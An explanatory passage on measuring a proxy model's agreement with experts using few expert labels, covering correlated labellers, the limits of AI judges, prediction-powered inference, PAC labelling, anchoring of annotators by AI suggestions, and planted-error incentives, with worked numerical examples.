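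Suppose three inspectors judge whether alloy samples are faulty, and half of the samples are. Anna is right 95% of the time, and Ben and Carl are each right 70% of the time, on faulty and sound samples alike. If Anna calls a sample faulty and the other two call it sound, a majority vote labels it sound. The formula gives 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0855 for faulty and 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245 for sound, so the probability that the sample is faulty is 78%.

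The accuracies come from how often the inspectors agree. Anna agrees with each of the others on 68% of samples, while Ben and Carl agree on 58%. If their errors are independent and all three do better than guessing, only accuracies of 95% for Anna and 70% for each of the others produce these rates.

Now suppose Ben and Carl learned from the same supervisor and always give the same answer, though they are still right only 70% of the time. Each agrees with Anna on 68% of samples. If errors were independent, these agreement rates would imply that Ben and Carl are 100% accurate and Anna is 68% accurate. The method therefore overrules Anna, the best inspector, whenever she disagrees with them, and its combined labels are right 70% of the time.

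A few expert labels would help, but more inspectors from the same supervisor would not. Ben and Carl would make about 15 mistakes on 50 samples with known answers. *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (2016) uses expert-labelled cases this way to learn how reliable each labeller is and how difficult each case is.

### AI labels in place of expert labels

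AI labels cost very little. *JudgeLM* (2023) presents a judge, which is a language model that grades other models' answers. The 100,000 GPT-4 judgements it used cost about $4,000, or four cents each.

Some test sets already depend on labels produced by a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of tools that review code, human experts scored 15 of the 54 test items, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that for most items, its agreement figures therefore measure agreement with a model.

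A judge can also rank good proxies in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy, and a tester uses its answers as the gold standard for two better models, both of which are right wherever the judge is right. The model with 85% accuracy repeats most of the judge's mistakes, so it agrees with the judge on 95% of questions. The model with 95% accuracy corrects most of those mistakes, so it agrees on only 85% and gets the lower score. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal always happens when every model under test improves on the judge in this way.

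*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most users of AI judges either treat the verdicts as truth or apply rough corrections. It proposes building the judge's error rates into the estimate of the proxy's accuracy. For example, if a judge passes 90% of a proxy's right decisions, 20% of its wrong ones, and 76% overall, the proxy is right 80% of the time, since 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. But the judge's error rates can differ from one proxy to another. A judge that shares a proxy's mistakes will pass more of its wrong decisions, so the tester needs some expert labels for that proxy's decisions.

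### Correcting cheap labels with a few expert ones

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines a large set of proxy labels with a small set of expert ones. It estimates an average by taking the average of the proxy labels and correcting it by the average gap between expert and proxy labels on the cases that have both.

Suppose an AI judge examines 100,000 of a proxy's decisions and flags 6% as departures from what the expert would decide. The expert then checks a separate random sample of 500 and finds 40 departures (8%). The judge flags 25 of the same 500 (5%), including 20 of the 40 she found. The judge's rate on the sample was three percentage points too low, so the corrected estimate for all decisions is 6% + 3% = 9%.

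Write n for the number of expert labels and N for the number of cases with only cheap ones. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(σ²_gap/n + σ²_cheap/N),

where σ²_gap is the variance of the gap between expert and cheap labels, and σ²_cheap is the variance of the cheap labels. In the example this gives 9% ± 1.9 points. The expert's 500 labels alone would give 8% ± 2.4 points.

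The interval is valid no matter how poor the judge is, provided that the expert's cases are a random sample and the judge did not learn from them. But it relies on a large-sample approximation. If the expert checked 59 decisions and neither she nor the judge found a departure, the estimated variance of the gap would be zero, and the interval would not reflect the uncertainty in her sample. Under the exact calculation, the departure rate could still be almost 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give versions that avoid the approximation.

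A poor judge can make the corrected interval wider than the one from expert labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this, apart from errors in estimating the weight, by weighting the cheap labels according to how well they predict the expert ones. With the best weight and an unlimited supply of cheap labels, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² of its usual value, where ρ is the correlation between cheap and expert labels. Each expert label is then worth

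1/(1 − ρ²)

ordinary ones.

| Correlation ρ | Worth of each expert label | Expert labels that match 500 ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 455 |
| 0.6 | 1.56 | 320 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 255 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 95 |

The correlation in the example is just over 0.6, so the judge's 100,000 verdicts are worth about 300 more expert labels. The supply of proxy labels can be limited, for example by the number of cells a laboratory has captured or patients a trial has enrolled. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives formulas for planning such studies. With a correlation of 0.6 and only one further proxy label for every expert label, each expert label is worth about 1.22 expert labels used alone.

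Like any average, the corrected figure doesn't show which decisions depart from the expert's or limit the largest departure.

### Why a weaker judge can at most halve the work

Testers most want help evaluating a new proxy that may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that correcting the judge's verdicts can then reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half. This holds when the judge agrees with the expert at least half the time, but no more often than the proxy is right. The result covers every unbiased method that picks the expert-checked cases at random.

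For example, suppose a proxy gets 900 of 1,000 decisions right, and a judge correctly assesses 900 of the 1,000. Each has made 100 mistakes. If the judge detects 70 of the proxy's mistakes, it misses 30, so its other 70 mistakes must be false alarms. Half of its 140 warnings are therefore false. That share stays the same however many of the proxy's mistakes the judge detects, and it is larger if the judge is less accurate.

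The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the expert's is

ρ² = [(v − w)/(1 − w)] × [(d − φ)/(1 − φ)],

where w is the proxy's error rate, φ is the share of decisions the judge flags, v is the share of its warnings that are correct, and d is the share of the proxy's errors that it detects. Since v is at most a half, the first bracket is at most a half. For any judge whose warnings are better than random, the second bracket lies between 0 and 1. So ρ² is at most a half, and each expert label is worth at most two.

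Most judges help less than this. In the example, a judge that detects all 100 errors but raises 100 false alarms makes each expert label as useful as 1.8 labels would be without a judge. If it detects only 50 errors and raises 50 false alarms, the figure is 1.25. A judge that approves everything doesn't help at all. All three judges agree with the expert on 90% of decisions, so a high rate of agreement is poor evidence that a judge will save expert time.

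Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, in which experts compare chatbots' answers. When the judge gave yes-or-no verdicts, the best possible gain stayed below two except when leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Having the judge output its confidence as a probability increased the gains, but they stayed below two when the judge was weaker than the model it graded.

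A judge can do better when checking is easier than deciding. For example, software that compares a ZIP code with the town on the envelope may catch misread digits more reliably than another digit reader. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the proxy, the theoretical maximum rises from two to four. But if the proxy is already right 98% of the time, such a judge must be right 99% of the time. The limit also applies to online workers who stand in for experts.

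### Sending only the uncertain cases to experts

Sometimes a firm needs the labels themselves, for example to build a test set. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, let an AI model label the cases it is confident about and have experts label the rest. The user chooses a limit ε on the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset and a risk α of exceeding it. The method has four steps:

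1. The AI model labels every case and gives each label an uncertainty score.
2. Experts label a random sample of the cases.
3. For each possible cut-off, calculate an upper limit on the wrong labels that would remain if the AI labelled everything up to that score.
4. Find the lowest cut-off at which this limit exceeds ε, and have experts label every case at or above it.

Trying many cut-offs doesn't raise the risk above α, for the same reason as with the release thresholds in *Trust or Escalate*. The guarantee here covers one fixed dataset, so it needs no assumption about future cases.

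Candès and colleagues ran the method 1,000 times on each of several datasets, with ε and α both set to 5%. GPT-4o labelled the texts, and the image classifier ResNet-152 labelled the ImageNet photographs. The last column gives the error rate that 95% of the runs did not exceed.

| Dataset | Error with AI labels only | Share that experts did not label | Error in the finished dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
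| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| Stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| ImageNet | 21.7% | 59.6% | 4.7% |

A fixed rule that accepted every label with a stated uncertainty below 10% was less reliable, leaving errors in 7.1% of the misinformation labels and 10.1% of the global-warming labels.

The savings depend on how well the uncertainty scores separate right labels from wrong ones. On the articles about politics, using GPT-4o alone saved about 14% of the expert labels, and using Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved about 8%. When a trained program chose between the two models for each article and re-estimated the uncertainty, the saving rose to about 42%.

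The limit applies to the whole dataset, but the errors are all among the AI's labels, so in an ImageNet run at the 4.7% level, nearly 8% of the AI's labels are wrong. If a dataset with up to 5% of its labels wrong becomes a gold standard, a proxy that differs from 3% of the labels could differ from the experts on as many as 8% of cases. The measured difference would be especially misleading if the proxy were the model that supplied the labels, because its own mistakes would count as correct.

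### When experts see the AI's answer first

An AI model may influence even an expert's labels. Software often suggests labels to annotators to save time, and Levy and colleagues measured how this affected their clinicians. Some saw ten suggested labels whenever they marked a phrase, and others saw none. The suggestions cut the median time to choose a label from six seconds to three.

The researchers removed the correct label from some of the lists to test the effect of wrong suggestions. On the affected phrases, the clinicians found and correctly labelled 53% of the concepts, compared with 76% for the other groups. They often chose a related label instead, such as "ultrasonography" for an echocardiogram. When the software had already marked and labelled phrases, the clinicians added fewer of their own but believed they were being thorough.

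A proxy should be tested against answers the expert gives without seeing the proxy's. Suppose a proxy departs from what the expert would decide alone on 8% of cases, but she sees its answer first and accepts half of these departures. The tester then measures 4%, and the proxy appears to meet a 5% bound. A larger sample would only make the tester more confident in the wrong figure. Prediction-powered inference has the same weakness, because it treats the expert's labels as correct. Two experts who see the same suggestion may also share its mistakes, and Dawid and Skene's method would then overrate them both.

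The tester can avoid all this by hiding the proxy's answer from reviewers, as Texas does with its essay readers, but then the suggestions no longer save time. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) instead proposes planting errors among the suggestions and paying reviewers a bonus for correcting them.

Yin and colleagues start with the difficulty of paying reviewers for accuracy. When the AI is nearly always right, a reviewer who accepts everything earns almost as much as one who checks carefully. In their simplest model, a reviewer who puts in effort e, from 0 to 1, catches a share e of the AI's errors, and the effort costs her e²/2 dollars per task. If she earns R dollars for each correct answer and the AI is wrong with probability p, her best choice is e = R × p. Getting her to catch half the errors takes $5 per correct answer when the AI is wrong 10% of the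 time, and $50 when it is wrong 1% of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that, as errors become rarer, the required pay also grows without limit under any other scheme that bases pay only on accuracy and never lets it fall below zero.

With planted errors, the reward no longer depends on how often the AI is wrong. If 5% of the suggestions are deliberately wrong and the reviewer earns $10 for each one she corrects, her best choice is e = 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. She catches half the errors, and the bonuses cost 25 cents a task on average.

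Planted errors work only if reviewers can't recognise them without checking the answer. An employer can make them by altering correct suggestions or by reusing mistakes that the AI made and someone later corrected. Genuine mistakes are harder to recognise as plants, but there may be too few of them. Planted errors also help to correct the measured disagreement rate. If the expert catches half of them and the tester measures 4% disagreement, the true rate is about 8%, provided the planted errors are as hard to notice as the natural ones.

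In their main experiments, Yin and colleagues used survey and protein data but simulated the reviewers with the same simple effort formula. The plan reduced the budget needed for a given precision by about 70% to 80%. Real clinicians may respond less to a bonus or more to professional pride, so the size of the saving will remain uncertain until someone tries the plan with people.

### Whether test labels can train the next model

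One reviewer of the 2018 paper by Gopakumar and colleagues asked whether assurance might take more expert labels than training did, and whether that is unavoidable. For a random test, the answer depends on how strict the bound on the proxy's rate of disagreement is. The number of new labels needed is about 3 divided by the bound, even if the test finds no disagreements, and it doesn't depend on how many labels the proxy learned from. The alloy network learned from 1,000 compositions. A bound of 1% would take 299 new labels and a bound of 0.1% would take 2,995, so any bound stricter than about 0.3% would take more labels than training did. AI labels can reduce the number where a good judge exists, though the halving result limits the reduction for the best proxies.

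Retraining the proxy on the test labels can improve it, but the retrained proxy then needs new test labels, because the old ones are now part of its training data.

*Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) shows that the same labels can sometimes be used both to train a model and to correct the estimate made from its predictions. The method divides the labels into, say, ten parts and trains ten models, each without one part. Each model then predicts the labels in the part it has not seen, and the errors in those predictions are used to correct the estimate. This is consistently more precise than using some labels only for training and the rest only for correction. The method suits a researcher who wants an average over many unlabelled cases, such as the average strength of a large set of alloys. It does not directly measure the errors of a single final model that a firm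 wants to release, because the errors come from ten other models, each trained on nine tenths of the labels.

Such a firm can still use every label twice, first for testing and then for training. A post office could test its proxy on this month's 59 readings, add them to the training data, and test the retrained proxy on next month's. Labels from a search for the largest deviation can also go into training, but they can't replace the random sample, because they come from cases where the proxy was likely to be wrong.

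Each retrained version is another chance for a bad proxy to pass by luck. If the post office plans ten versions and wants at most a 5% risk of ever approving one whose disagreement rate exceeds 5%, it can allow a 0.5% risk per test. Each version then needs 104 readings without a disagreement instead of 59, or 1,040 in all.
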